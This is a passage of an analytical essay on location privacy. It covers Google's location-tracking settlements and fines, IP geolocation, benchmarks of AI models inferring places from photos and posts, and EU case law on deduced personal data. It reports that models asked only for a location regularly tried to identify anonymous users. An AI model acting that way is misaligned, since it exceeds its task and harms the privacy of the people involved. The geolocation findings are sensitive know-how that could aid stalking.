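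Turning off one setting had no effect on the other. Until at least mid-2018, though, Google's help page told Android users: "With Location History off, the places you go are no longer stored." That quotation comes from the findings of forty state attorneys general, in an *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* that the Iowa Attorney General's Office has posted. Google signed the document without admitting the findings. According to the states, Google could still track a user who had Location History off through:

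- other account settings, such as Web & App Activity;
- Location Accuracy, an Android feature that supplies a phone's position to apps;
- Google's own apps on the phone;
- scans for nearby Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals;
- the IP address;
- data from marketing partners and other companies' apps.

These sources range from recorded location, such as a GPS fix that Google Maps saves, to estimated location. A Wi-Fi scan only lists the routers within range, so Google has to compare the list with a database of router locations to estimate a position. An IP address needs a similar lookup.

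Estimating location from searches is closer to inference. The states noted that Google kept information that "could implicitly reveal a user's location", such as the places people entered into Maps. Someone who asks for directions from a hotel at 11 p.m. is probably staying there, although the request isn't a location record.

Even with both settings off, Google collected location when people used Search, Maps or its app store, and sometimes attached it to their accounts without showing it to them. If they signed out, Google collected the same type of information and stored it under a unique code instead of a name. Google also used location to choose ads for users who had switched off personalised advertising.

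Google had a commercial reason to keep the data because it could tell advertisers how many people saw an ad and then visited the shop. The states called this a unique selling point for its advertising business.

### The Associated Press story

On 13 August 2018 the Associated Press reported that Google's apps and websites kept tracking people who had turned Location History off. Google responded three days later by changing its help page to explain that the setting did not affect other location services on the device, but it did not change the feature (Fleishman, 2018, *After Google Gets Caught Tracking Users’ Locations Without Permission, It Makes Changes*).

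The change made the page more accurate, but it didn't help people who had already made their choice based on the old one. The states also objected to Google's silence about Web & App Activity. Until 2018, Google didn't mention that setting when people created an account. Its December 2017 privacy policy gave Location History as an example of how it stored location but didn't name Web & App Activity.

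### The American settlements

The story prompted the states' investigation, according to *Google settles charges of user location-tracking for $391.5 million* (Collins, 2022). The states announced the settlement on 14 November 2022, and it was the largest multistate privacy settlement that attorneys general had ever reached. Minnesota's share was about $8.25 million, according to *Attorney General Ellison reaches historic settlement with Google over location-tracking practices* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2022).

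Google agreed to tell users whether its settings collect location and how they can disable those settings, delete the data and limit how long Google keeps it. According to Courthouse News, Google must also maintain a web page about its location practices, get express consent before giving a user's precise location to third parties, automatically delete most personally identifying location data between 30 and 180 days after collection, and report on its compliance every year for four years.

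The states relied almost entirely on general consumer protection laws, which forbid businesses from misleading their customers. Virginia, for example, used its Consumer Protection Act. Its dedicated privacy law did not take effect until January 2023.

California was not among the forty. On 14 September 2023 its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a separate $93 million settlement. Bonta alleged that Google had deceived people into turning on Location History and had also misled them about Web & App Activity. JURIST's *California AG announces $93M settlement with Google* (2023) reports that the proposed judgment would require Google to stop misrepresenting its location tracking, notify users when tracking is on, maintain a page of disclosures and send compliance reports to the Attorney General.

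Texas received far more money, $1.375 billion, in a settlement that resolved two lawsuits from 2022. One, under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, concerned location tracking and Google's "Incognito" private browsing mode, and the other concerned biometric data such as face scans. The Texas Attorney General's Office (2025) announced the agreement in principle on 9 May 2025, and its final execution followed on 31 October, according to the law firm Bracewell (2025). The total doesn't show how much was for the location claims.

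Google settled those claims after a Texas appeals court had unanimously ruled, in January 2025, that the company lacked sufficient ties to the state for the location suit to go ahead there. Bloomberg Law's *Google Escapes Texas Suit Over Location Tracking, Search History* (2025) reports that Texas hadn't shown that any of Google's 5,500 employees in the state made the allegedly misleading statements. The ruling didn't address whether the statements were misleading. The Texas Lawbook reports that the case had reached the Texas Supreme Court when both sides asked for a pause to negotiate, which the court granted hours before the settlement was announced.

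Google said that the Texas settlement covered "old claims" about policies it had "long since changed" (Bloomberg Government, *Google to Pay Texas $1.4 Billion to End Privacy Cases*, 2025) and that it required no new product changes (Michigan Public, 2025).

The states relied on laws against misleading statements, so most of what Google promised was better disclosure. The deletion deadlines and the consent rule in the forty-state settlement go further, because they limit what Google can do with the data even after it has disclosed its practices.

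### Why California did not use the CCPA

Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and false advertising laws, although the state had its own privacy statute, the CCPA, by then. Timing probably explains much of this choice. The CCPA took effect on 1 January 2020 and the Attorney General could enforce it only from July of that year, while the forty states dated Google's misleading statements from at least 2014 to at least 2019.

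The original CCPA was also poorly suited to anything Google did after that. It required businesses to give notice of what they collected and why, so a notice that concealed location tracking would have violated it. But its main opt-out covered the *sale* of personal information, and Google kept the data and sold advertising based on it. The right to limit, which covers a company's own use of data, did not begin until 2023. Until 2023, a business could also avoid a penalty by correcting an alleged violation within 30 days of a warning, so replacing a misleading help page might have been enough.

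The CCPA still covered this data, since its list of personal information included IP addresses and geolocation data from the start. But the early act had no strong rule about what a company could do with location information it kept for itself. By the time of the General Motors case, the act limited unexpected uses, and California relied on that limit.

The older laws also had an advantage for the state, because a false advertising claim doesn't depend on the CCPA's definition of precise geolocation. According to Hunton, Bonta's complaint referred to "precise geolocation information", which sounds like the CCPA's term. But California had to show that Google's statements were likely to deceive people, and it didn't matter for that purpose whether a position came from a satellite or an IP address, or how large an area it covered.

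### The Irish inquiry

European consumer organisations had complained about the same practices in 2018. The complaints went to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which is Google's lead data protection regulator in the EU because Google's European headquarters is in Dublin. On 4 February 2020 the DPC opened its own inquiry into whether Google processed location data lawfully and transparently (Data Protection Commission, 2020). Two years after the complaints, the consumer federation BEUC protested in *Commercial surveillance by Google. Long delay in GDPR complaints* that a decision was still far off.

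It took until 21 September 2026. The DPC fined Google €403 million, the fourth-largest privacy fine it has issued, and gave the company six months to bring its processing into line, which takes the deadline to March 2027. The decision covers the period from 25 May 2018, when the GDPR began to apply, to the day the inquiry opened. Coker (2026), in *Google Hit with €403m GDPR Fine Over Location Data Practices*, sets out the findings:

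- Google's processing of location data in Web & App Activity and Location History was neither lawful nor fair.
- Google could not demonstrate that its processing in Location Accuracy was lawful, fair and transparent.
- Google was not transparent enough about any of the three features.
- Google kept location data from Web & App Activity and Location History for longer than necessary.

The finding on Location Accuracy is the most relevant to estimated location, because that feature works out a phone's position partly from the signals around it. On lawfulness and fairness, Coker reports that Google failed to prove compliance, which was enough for a breach because the GDPR puts the burden of proof on the controller. The Associated Press report in Fortune's *Google fined €403 million by EU over location data privacy violations* (2026) describes the finding more broadly, as a failure to process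 that data lawfully, fairly and transparently.

The DPC could find against Google without showing that Google had made a false promise. The DPC's deputy commissioner, Graham Doyle, said that people may not have known that Google was using their location to influence them with ads or to guess their interests. Under the GDPR, that is a failure of fairness and transparency regardless of what a help page said. Keeping data too long was itself a breach of the GDPR, whereas the American states could address it only by negotiating deletion deadlines.

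Google responded much as it had in Texas, saying that the case concerned "historical policies" and that it had improved its practices from 2019 onwards. That may be true of many of those practices, but the period covered by the DPC's inquiry runs into 2020, and the order to comply within six months suggests that the regulator was not satisfied that everything had been fixed. Duball reports in *Ireland's DPC fines Google 403M euros to close 2020 location data inquiry* that the DPC did not publish its full decision on the day of the fine. The DPC has said that the inquiry's outcome would inform its decision on the original complaints, so the fine may not be the last step.

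### When an IP address is personal data

All of the Irish findings depend on the data being personal. This is easy to show for people signed in to a Google account, since Google knows whose account it is. It is harder to show for an IP address with no account attached. The leading case on that question is *Breyer* (C-582/14), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 19 October 2016.

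Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party politician, objected that federal government websites kept visitors' IP addresses after each visit, along with the time and the pages they opened. The government kept these logs to defend against cyberattacks. Breyer's address was dynamic, meaning his internet provider could assign him a new one each time he connected. The websites couldn't tell who he was from the address, because only his provider could match it to a customer.

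The court held that data could be personal even if no single party held all the information needed to identify someone. The test was whether the website operator had means of getting the rest that it was reasonably likely to use. It would have no such means if the law prohibited identification, or if identification took so much time, money and labour that the risk was insignificant in practice. In Germany, though, an operator hit by a cyberattack could apparently go to the authorities, who could obtain the customer's details from the provider. If the German courts confirmed that, the address was personal data for the government even though it didn't know Breyer's name.

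He won only in part, because the court also held that German law could not bar an operator from keeping such addresses unless the operator's legitimate interest in keeping its sites running was weighed first.

*Breyer* interpreted the directive that preceded the GDPR, but recital 26 of the GDPR keeps the same test, which considers the means reasonably likely to be used to identify a person. Recital 30 lists IP addresses among the online identifiers that can help to identify people. Whether an IP address is personal data still depends on who holds it. An internet provider can immediately identify its customer from the address. A hobbyist whose server logs visitors from a country where he has no legal way to learn their names can reasonably argue that the addresses are anonymous to him. The 2025 ruling on the Single Resolution Board takes a similar approach to pseudonymised data.

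Google would struggle to make the hobbyist's argument even about signed-out users, because the unique code on their location information singles each of them out.

*Breyer* was about identifying the user of an IP address, so the court had no reason to consider the user's location. But once an IP address relates to an identifiable person, so does any location inferred from it. Even a vague estimate such as "probably in Salzburg" is then personal data, because the GDPR sets no minimum precision for information about a person.

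### How much an IP address reveals about place

An IP address contains no coordinates, so specialist companies build databases that match addresses to places. Internet registries allocate addresses in blocks to providers and other organisations, and the companies estimate each block's location from registration records, signal travel times, and positions reported by devices on the same connection. Looking up an address returns the estimate for its block.

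An IP address usually places a user in the right country and often in the right city. Gray and Sanderson's estimate, a city or a state, is a fair summary. The location can be wrong because a phone's traffic may join the internet through its operator's equipment in another city, or because a virtual private network replaces the user's address with its own. But a university or a company with its own block of addresses may be easy to place at a single campus.

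The coordinates that an IP database returns can look much more exact than they are. In 2016 the journalist Kashmir Hill explained why strangers and police officers had been turning up for years at a Kansas farm in search of stolen phones, hackers and runaway children. MaxMind, a company that sells IP lookups, knew only that certain addresses were somewhere in the United States. It gave those addresses, more than 600 million of them, a default point near the middle of the country that happened to be on the farm.

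An IP address reveals much more when combined with other data. A home connection may keep the same address for weeks. If a phone in the household reports its GPS position over that connection, a company that also receives data from a laptop on the connection can place the laptop at the same house, even if the laptop has no GPS receiver and its owner has refused every location request. Google is unusually well placed to combine such data, so a rule that applied to each signal separately would not cover much of what Google can learn.

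### What made the estimates count as location

The forty-state assurance defines location information as any information "used to identify" where a user or device is. Its examples include GPS coordinates, IP addresses, cell towers, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. An IP address therefore counts as location information when Google uses it to decide that a reader is in Cleveland and should see an ad for a shop there, but not when Google uses it only to send a web page back to the right computer.

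The assurance separately defines precise location information as a user's or device's latitude and longitude. The consent rule on sharing protects only a user's precise location, but the disclosure duties cover less precise location, including a town that Google has guessed from an IP address.

The DPC seems to have taken an equally broad view. In the Associated Press's paraphrase, the DPC described location data as personal data that Google collects and that "can be used to infer someone's location". By that description, an IP address would count as location data even before anyone used it to estimate a location. But the description was for the press, and the DPC may have defined the term more narrowly in its decision.

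The phrase "any information or data" is broad enough to also cover a place that a model infers from a photo. But all the examples in the assurance are technical signals, such as Bluetooth scans, and the list ends with "any other similar information", while a photo of a skyline isn't very similar to those signals. The assurance also binds only Google, and no court tested its definition.

The argument based on what users were told applies more easily to locations inferred from photos. Suppose the site that hosts the woman's balcony photo promises to remove her location, deletes the coordinates from the file, and then uses a vision-language model on the photo to choose local ads for her. The site would be in much the same position as Google was with Location History, because it stopped using one source of her location, led her to believe it had stopped using all of them, and used another. A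 state attorney general could bring that case without deciding whether an inferred address is geolocation data. If the site had promised nothing, the state would have to argue that the site's silence was misleading, which is harder. Under the GDPR, the site would need a lawful basis and a clear explanation in either case.

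## How AI models work out location from photographs and text

Ordinary software can read the coordinates stored in a photo file. Once the site has deleted them, a vision-language model has to infer the balcony photo's location from the picture itself, and its answer can be exactly right or on the wrong continent.

### What the models have learned

Developers train these models on huge numbers of images paired with text, mostly captions from the web, and many captions name a place. A model trained on thousands of pictures captioned "Lisbon" learns to associate the word with tiled façades, yellow trams and Portuguese street signs. It learns to link road markings, roof shapes and vegetation to countries and towns in the same way, without needing a map or images labelled with coordinates.

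Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether training on text as well as images matters. They ran images through general-purpose models that nobody had trained to locate photos, then used a simple linear formula to predict each image's latitude and longitude from the models' internal numbers. A score of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean no better than always guessing the average position. Models trained only on images mostly averaged below 0.3. The larger models trained on images with text averaged above 0.4 and reached about 0.8 on landmarks and streets.

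The text-trained models' advantage wasn't explained by size. One with 600 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) beat an image-only model with 7 billion, and both had learned from the same dataset. Photos of signs and writing helped the text-trained models somewhat and the others hardly at all. Every model got little information about location from close-ups of food and household objects.

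A model may have seen a famous photo with its coordinates during training and be repeating them. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked for this in two current models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, using 4,536 public photos from Flickr. Only about 0.5% of each model's answers fell within 10 metres of the true position. A system that searches a database of photos with known positions, including 467 of the test photos, did so for 14%. Gemini and GPT therefore seem to have worked out most of their answers instead of recalling them.

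A chatbot may also use information other than the photo. The programmer Simon Willison tried OpenAI's o3 model in April 2025 and had to switch off ChatGPT's memory first, because the model drew on his earlier conversations (Willison (2025), in *Watching o3 guess a photo’s location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*). An answer that uses this memory combines an inference from the photo with information the company already held about the user.

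### What counts as a correct answer

Researchers usually report the share of a model's guesses that fall within 1, 25, 200, 750 and 2,500 km of the true position. *GeoBiaset* (Niccoli, Dani and colleagues, 2026) describes these distances as roughly street, city, region, country and continent level.

The research counts a guess within 1 km as "street level", but California's radius is 1,850 feet, or 564 metres. A guess 900 metres from the woman's location would therefore count as a street-level success in the research but fall outside California's radius. A circle with a radius of 1 km covers more than three times the area of California's. The research figures therefore overstate how often a model gets within California's distance. They don't determine whether the data are precise geolocation, since California's definition has no accuracy requirement.

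### From specialist systems to general chatbots

In 2008 Hays and Efros located photos by comparing each one with millions of Flickr photos whose positions they knew and using the closest matches. In 2023 Haas, Skreta and colleagues at Stanford presented PIGEON, a specialised model trained on Google Street View images. About 40% of its guesses were within 25 km of the correct location. In 2024 Mendes, Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4V, a general model, could compete with specialised models at locating photos. They also compiled GPTGeoChat, a set of 1,000 photos like those people post on social media.

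*Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed et al., 2025) tested 25 models on four sets of images with the metadata removed. The best model, GPT-4.1, placed 61% of the photos in one set, GPTGeoChat, within 1 km of their true location, a figure often cited in discussions of privacy. It placed 23% and 19% of the photos in two Flickr sets within the same distance. On street-view scenes from around the world, it placed only 11.6% within 100 km.

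The type of photo therefore mattered at least as much as the model. About 85% of the GPTGeoChat photos contain writing, and about half come from the United States. The 61% figure is a fair guide to the risk for somebody who posts a picture of a café with its name over the door. The Flickr results are probably a better guide for a balcony view with no sign in it.

### Results on current models

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026) tested how accurately AI models could locate 6,000 Flickr photos spread across the continents. The test excluded images that nobody could place, such as extreme close-ups, and the models had no metadata, search or other tools. Anthropic's strongest model on the test, Claude Mythos Preview, had a median error of 37 km, meaning half its guesses were closer than that, and it placed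 23.7% of the photos within 1 km of their true location. The median error was 181 km for Claude Opus 5 and 384 km for Claude Sonnet 5.

For comparison, Anthropic used results from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess the location of Street View scenes. The top 0.01% of players had a median error of 151 km, and Anthropic concluded that the best models are approaching superhuman ability on outdoor photos. The comparison is rough because the players saw different pictures and could look around the scene, which should have helped them, but these differences don't easily explain a gap of more than 100 km.

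Mythos Preview's guesses also varied widely in accuracy. Nearly a quarter were in about the right neighbourhood, while half missed by more than the width of most cities. Someone who receives a single answer has no easy way to know how accurate it is.

Jiang and colleagues report the most complete figures for models from other companies. The table shows the share of images that each model placed within each distance of the true location, for the 4,536 Flickr photos and for 5,000 street-view images.

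| Distance | Rough level | Gemini 3.8 Flash, Flickr | GPT-6.1 Sol, Flickr | Gemini 3.8 Flash, street view | GPT-6.1 Sol, street view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | street | 24.3% | 17.2% | 7.0% | 6.1% |
| 25 km | city | 41.0% | 29.0% | 15.7% | 11.7% |
| 200 km | region | 54.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% | 26.8% |
| 750 km | country | 70.3% | 56.3% | 64.5% | 53.4% |
| 2,500 km | continent | 81.8% | 71.3% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

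The street-view figures at 1 km are inflated because 274 of the 5,000 images have their coordinates printed on the picture, where a model can read them. Those images probably account for most of the 7%. When Jiang and colleagues excluded them, fewer than one image in 200 was located to within 100 metres. Printed coordinates can also remain in a picture after a website has removed the location metadata from the file.

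Gemini 3.8 Flash placed 7.5% of the Flickr photos within 100 metres of their true location, and GPT-6.1 Sol placed 5.7%. An error of 100 metres is well inside California's 1,850-foot radius (about 564 metres). Gemini's success rate at that radius must lie between 7.5% and the 24.3% it achieved at 1 km.

*Where or Who?* mainly examines whether the standard tests are fair, and finds that they mostly aren't. In the street-view set, 98% of the test images came from accounts whose other images were in the training data, so specialised systems could do well by recognising a contributor's camera and habits instead of the place. When the researchers separated the accounts, the leading specialist, PLONK, fell from 74% of countries correct to 47%. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had no such help, stayed at 66% and moved into first place. General chatbots are therefore better than the specialists at locating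 an unfamiliar person's photos, though the older rankings made them look less capable, and anyone can open one in a browser.

Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public sources, ran a smaller test that avoids the memorisation problem by using photos that had never been online. In *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, Postma and Ramalho (2026) gave a range of models 52 such photos. Several models placed at least 10 of them within 1 km, and the best placed more than half within 25 km. Claude Opus, Claude Fable and Gemini 4 Argon did best. No model came close to finding the exact spot reliably, which Bellingcat's investigations depend on. The sample is small, and the group deliberately chose harder photos than in its 2025 rounds, but the share placed within 1 km is in line with the much larger Flickr tests.

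### Finding a home from what someone writes

Text can reveal a location without naming it. In 2023 Staab, Vero and colleagues gave language models the posts of 520 Reddit users and asked for personal details such as location, income and sex. The best model, GPT-4, got up to about 85% of the details right at the first attempt. In one of their examples the writer complains about waiting at a junction to make a hook turn, an unusual manoeuvre that points to Melbourne. They typically asked the models for a city, not a street address.

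*Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) compared models with people experienced with search engines. Both had to infer twelve attributes, including location, from social media posts that combined images and text. The people averaged 36%, and every model did better in far less time. The profiles were synthetic, so their clues may have been tidier than real ones. For location, images sometimes added little to what the text already revealed.

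In the same September 2026 study, Anthropic tested models on real tweets from a public collection of geotagged posts from 2010. The researchers hid the coordinates and gave the models a search tool and one week of posts from each of 1,697 users. They defined a user's home as the centre of the small area from which that person had sent the most messages. Mythos Preview had a median error of 20.1 km, and the weakest of the six models had a median error of about 31 km. Always guessing New York, where many of the users lived, would have given a median error of 727 km.

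An error of 20 km is enough to find the right metropolitan area and nowhere near enough to find a house. But 135 users, or 8%, had at least one model land within 1 km of the assumed home. Anthropic looked at why:

- 95 of the 135 had mentioned something specific, such as a street, a venue or a university building.
- 17 had given themselves away through dialect, local broadcasters, sports teams and similar habits of speech or interest.
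- 23 were probably luck, where the model knew the metropolitan area, guessed its centre, and the user happened to live nearby.

The users a model located most precisely had usually published the decisive fact themselves, though perhaps without thinking of it as an address. The 17 users in the middle group are more troubling for privacy law, because none of their posts looks like location information on its own.

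The 8% combines the results of six models, so no single model can have found more than that. The test also assumed that users lived where they tweeted most, which could be an office or a college library. But Anthropic blocked any search that contained a user's own words, and it suspects that models without such restrictions would do better. To test whether the models had memorised the old dataset, it gave them the pseudonyms of 185 users and no posts, and they did no better than the New York guess.

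### Errors, and who bears them

Accuracy varies considerably by region. *From Pixels to Places* (2025), which introduced the IMAGEO-Bench test, found models more accurate in North America, Western Europe and Australia than elsewhere, and better on California and Florida than on other American states. *Where on Earth?* (2025) used 810 images from around the world and found scores up to 42.7% higher in some areas than in others. Web search and longer reasoning didn't reliably help when a picture contained few clues.

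The training data are the likely cause of these gaps. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify the country each caption referred to in three large collections of English image captions, for pictures of twenty common things such as houses and flags. Of the captions that named a place, 48% referred to the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, 3.8% to African countries and 1.8% to South American countries. A country's share correlated closely with the size of its economy. In Spanish captions, South America's share was 26.4%, so a model trained on more languages should have fewer gaps. The link is hard to confirm for the strongest models because the companies that make them don't publish their training data.

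These gaps give people in poorly covered places a little accidental privacy, but they also lead to more wrong answers, which can hurt people who have nothing to do with the photo. A model that confidently names the wrong building could cause the same trouble as the IP database did at the Kansas farm.

A model can also go wrong because of who is in the picture. Niccoli and colleagues took 329 real photos, balanced across seven parts of the world, and used an image generator to insert a person into each. They varied the person's apparent race, gender and clothing but left the place unchanged, which gave them 9,541 images. When the person's apparent race didn't match the region, continent-level accuracy fell by 16% to 47%, depending on the model. For some groups, a person who did match the region improved the guesses.

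The models evidently used the person as a clue to the place. They relied more on a landmark when the photo contained one and on the face when it didn't, but the effect persisted even when they recognised a landmark. The image generator also altered the backgrounds somewhat, but tests with the inserted area masked showed that this didn't fully explain the drop. Niccoli and colleagues tested specialised systems and models with downloadable weights, so the strongest commercial models may behave differently. If they behave the same way, a woman of Indian descent photographed on her own balcony in Vienna is more likely than her neighbours to be placed in the wrong country.

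### What the companies have done

Most people first heard of this ability in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3. According to TechSpot, users uploaded images such as restaurant menus and selfies and told the model to imagine it was playing GeoGuessr. The ability was not new. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT is now a potent tool for finding the locations of photos* cites TechCrunch's finding that the older GPT-4o often gave the same correct answer.

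In a statement to TechCrunch, quoted in PetaPixel's *When AI Can Geolocate a Photo* (2025), OpenAI said visual reasoning was useful for accessibility, research and identifying locations in emergencies. The company also said it had trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information and had added safeguards against identifying private individuals in images. These measures cover who is in a photo better than where it was taken, so a model can decline to identify a woman on a balcony but still give the location of her building.

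Refusals also varied between OpenAI's models. In tests by Grainge and colleagues, o4-mini gave no usable answer 61% of the time, largely because it refused. The figure was 33% for o3, released alongside it, and zero for GPT-4.1. If o4-mini refused, a user could submit the same photo to another OpenAI model and get a better answer than o4-mini would have given.

OpenAI says in a privacy document that it trains its models to reject requests for private or sensitive personal information, even when the information is already online. A home address clearly qualifies, but the place where somebody took a holiday photo may not, and a model often can't tell from the picture which one the user wants. In the autumn 2026 tests, GPT-6.1 Sol placed 77% of the street-view images within 2,500 km of their true locations, so it refused at most 23% of them. That is unsurprising for pictures of empty roads,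 and the result doesn't show how the model responds when a user says they want to find a particular person.

Anthropic's usage policy, revised in 2025, forbids using the company's models to track a person's physical location without consent, though a single guess from a single photo may not count as tracking. In September 2026 the company also announced classifiers, automatic filters that detect and block certain requests, but it describes them in detail only for weapons development. Anthropic's own tweet experiment is a reason to want similar filters for requests about people, because the models were asked only to find a location but regularly tried to identify the anonymous users as well.

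Some products are built specifically to work out where photos were taken. The American company Graylark Technologies closed public access to its tool GeoSpy in January 2025, after the news site 404 Media asked about it. This kept out casual users, including would-be stalkers, but Graylark kept selling to the police. *Спрятаться не выйдет даже в туалете* (Antipov, 2026), an October 2026 article on the Russian news site SecurityLab, describes a police tool called Raven that looks for specific addresses from the interior of a room, without metadata or a view from a window. This claim needs independent testing, because the published benchmarks consist mainly of outdoor scenes.

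Another limit of company policies is that they bind only people who use the company's service. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, placed 16.7% of Anthropic's 6,000 photos within 1 km of their true location, close to the 18.0% for Opus 5. When someone runs it on their own computer, no provider monitors the requests. This is part of the background to *Nowhere to Hide?*, in which the campaign group Privacy International examines what existing privacy law can do about AI geolocation.

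## How the EU's highest court treats deduced information

When a vision-language model identifies the building in the balcony photo, the address is a deduction. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has ruled on deduced facts including people's sexual orientation, illnesses and creditworthiness, but not on a deduced location. Those rulings are the best available guide to how it would treat the address.

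### The Lithuanian declaration

The central ruling is the CJEU's *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), case C-184/20. OT ran an environmental organisation in Lithuania that received public money. People in such posts had to file a declaration of private interests with an ethics commission, which published most of it online. The declaration had to name the person's spouse, cohabitee or partner, and list gifts worth more than €150 and transactions above €3,000. OT never filed one, and in February 2018 the commission found that he had broken the law. He sued, arguing that the duty didn't apply to him and that publication would invade his privacy and that of anyone he had to name.

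Lithuanian law already barred the commission from publishing "special personal data", which included data about sex life. The court in Vilnius pointed out that a partner's name, though not ordinarily put in that category, can show that somebody lives with a person of the same sex. It asked the CJEU whether publishing such details amounted to processing special category data.

On 1 August 2022 the CJEU ruled that it did. The judges accepted that the names were not sensitive in themselves, but held it was enough that someone could work out a person's sexual orientation from them "by means of an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction".

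The court has read Article 9 of the GDPR as covering deduced information in every category it lists. The article bans the processing of data "revealing" ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, and of data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation. The court's Advocate General, who advises it before it rules, had observed that "revealing" fits indirect disclosure well, while "concerning" suggests a more direct link. On that reading, Article 9 would protect a deduced religion but might not protect a deduced sexual orientation. The judges rejected this distinction. They reasoned that the two words must be close in meaning, because the GDPR defines health data as data that "reveal" something about a person's health. They added that the stronger protection would lose much of its effect if it did not cover indirect disclosure.

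The CJEU's answer is limited to publication on an authority's website and mentions only sexual orientation, although the question had also covered political opinions and trade union membership. The deduction was also easy, because a partner's first name usually shows the partner's sex. Later cases involved much less certain deductions.

### When a conclusion about someone is personal data

Only personal data can be special category data, and the court was at first restrictive about when conclusions about a person count as personal data. In *YS and Others* (C-141/12 and C-372/12), decided in July 2014, applicants for Dutch residence permits asked to see an internal note in their files, in which the case officer set out their details and explained how the law applied to them. The immigration service had stopped releasing these notes because the requests took up too much time.

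The CJEU held that the applicant's details in the note, such as nationality and religion, were personal data, but that the legal analysis was not, because it was information about how the authority had applied the law. The court added that access to the analysis would mainly help applicants scrutinise the authority's decision, and that data protection law was not meant to provide access to administrative documents.

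Three years later, in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (C-434/16, 2017), the court took a much broader view. Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed the same open-book exam four times. He asked the accountancy institute for all the data it held on him and received 17 documents, but not his exam script. The Irish regulator told him that exam scripts were not generally personal data and declined to investigate.

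The CJEU held that both Nowak's answers and the examiner's comments were Nowak's personal data. The definition of personal data covers "any information", which includes opinions and assessments if they relate to the person. Information relates to a person if it is linked to them "by reason of its content, purpose or effect". The examiner's comments were linked to Nowak in all three ways. They expressed a view of his performance, the examiner wrote them to record that view, and they could affect Nowak's career.

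An examiner's comments are much like a case officer's analysis, so *YS* and *Nowak* are in tension. The court distinguished them by what a person could do with access. Nowak could check whether the institute had mixed up his exam script with someone else's, or ask it to destroy the script once the result was final, and both would protect his privacy. The CJEU has not overruled *YS*, but since *Nowak* it probably covers little beyond legal reasoning.

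The CJEU's *Case C-487/21* (2023) is closer to the situation of inferred location, because a company had drawn the conclusion at issue. An Austrian man, F.F., asked the credit agency CRIF for a copy of his data and got a summary. The court held that personal data include information that results from processing other personal data, such as an assessment of someone's creditworthiness. It also held that the copy must be a faithful and intelligible reproduction of the data. The law firm Wiggin explains that the controller may therefore have to supply context when data have been generated from other data. Someone who asks a company for an inferred address might be entitled to see the photo or posts it came from, if the address made no sense without them.

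### Uncertain and false deductions

*Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21) concerned website visits, which are weaker evidence of sensitive traits than a spouse's name is of sexual orientation. Germany's competition authority had objected to Facebook collecting data on its users' activity on other companies' sites and apps, some of them for dating or health. In July 2023 the CJEU held that such visits can reveal special category data, whether or not the information is correct and whether or not Meta wanted to learn anything sensitive. The law firm Baker McKenzie groups this case with *OT* and a later pharmacy case as the rulings that clarify the line between ordinary and sensitive data.

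*Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23), decided in October 2024, concerned a German pharmacist who sold pharmacy-only, non-prescription medicines on Amazon. A competitor sued because the pharmacist had not obtained customers' consent to process health data. The data were the customers' names, delivery addresses and orders.

Advocate General Szpunar had proposed a fairly strict test. According to the law firm Härting, he wanted courts to consider the data's content and all the circumstances and ask whether anyone could infer the customer's health with a degree of certainty. He noted that people often buy such medicines to keep at home or for someone else. The judges rejected this test. An order links a medicine and its uses to an identifiable person, and they considered that enough even if it was only probable that the customer would take the medicine.

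*Russmedia* (C-492/23), decided on 2 December 2025, concerned false information. Somebody had placed an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace website that presented a woman, without her consent, as offering sexual services and included her photos and phone number. The CJEU treated the claims as data about her sex life and therefore as special category data. EU Law Analysis (2025), a legal blog, reports that this was the case whether or not the claims were true. The stricter rules for such data therefore applied to the website operator even though the advertisement was false.

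Each earlier ruling had widened the category, but in July 2026 the CJEU declined to widen it further in *Case C-474/24*, known as *NADA Austria*. Four athletes objected to the online publication of their doping bans, arguing that the notices disclosed data about their health. The court repeated that a deduction can be enough, but held that these notices generally did not support one. A notice that somebody broke a doping rule reveals nothing about their health, and even the name of the banned substance is generally insufficient. It can become health data in combination with other information, for example if the athlete took the substance for a medical condition without applying for permission.

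*NADA Austria* and *Lindenapotheke* both involved a substance linked to a named person. The cases seem to differ in what that link normally indicates. People usually buy medicine because somebody is ill, whereas athletes usually take banned substances to win. The court left the Austrian judges to decide what the particular notices in *NADA Austria* revealed.

### The address as personal data

Regulators had advised that a guess can be personal data before any of these rulings. In June 2007, the Article 29 Working Party, the body of national regulators that also wrote the 2011 opinion on phone location, adopted *Opinion 4/2007 on the concept of personal data*. It advised that information need not be true or proven to be personal data. Data protection law lets people see and challenge information about them because some of it will be wrong. The Working Party also counted assessments as personal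 data, such as an insurer's view that a customer is not expected to die soon.

The opinion also set out a test very like the one the CJEU later used in *Nowak*, with "result" in place of "effect". In one of its examples, a taxi company tracks its cars by satellite so that it can send the nearest one to each customer. Strictly speaking, the data are about cars, but they also let the company check whether drivers speed or take sensible routes. The regulators therefore concluded that the data can relate to the drivers as well.

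The same reasoning covers the balcony photo. If a site runs the photo through a model and stores the resulting address in the woman's account, the address is linked to her by its content, because it states where she was and perhaps where she lives. If a stranger uses a service to find her, the address is also linked to her by purpose, and by effect if he turns up at her door. An address in her profile is information about her, although the site might argue, as the Austrian regulator did about phone masts, that the model identified a building and not a person. That argument would be fair for a project that sorted pictures of façades by city and discarded everything else about them.

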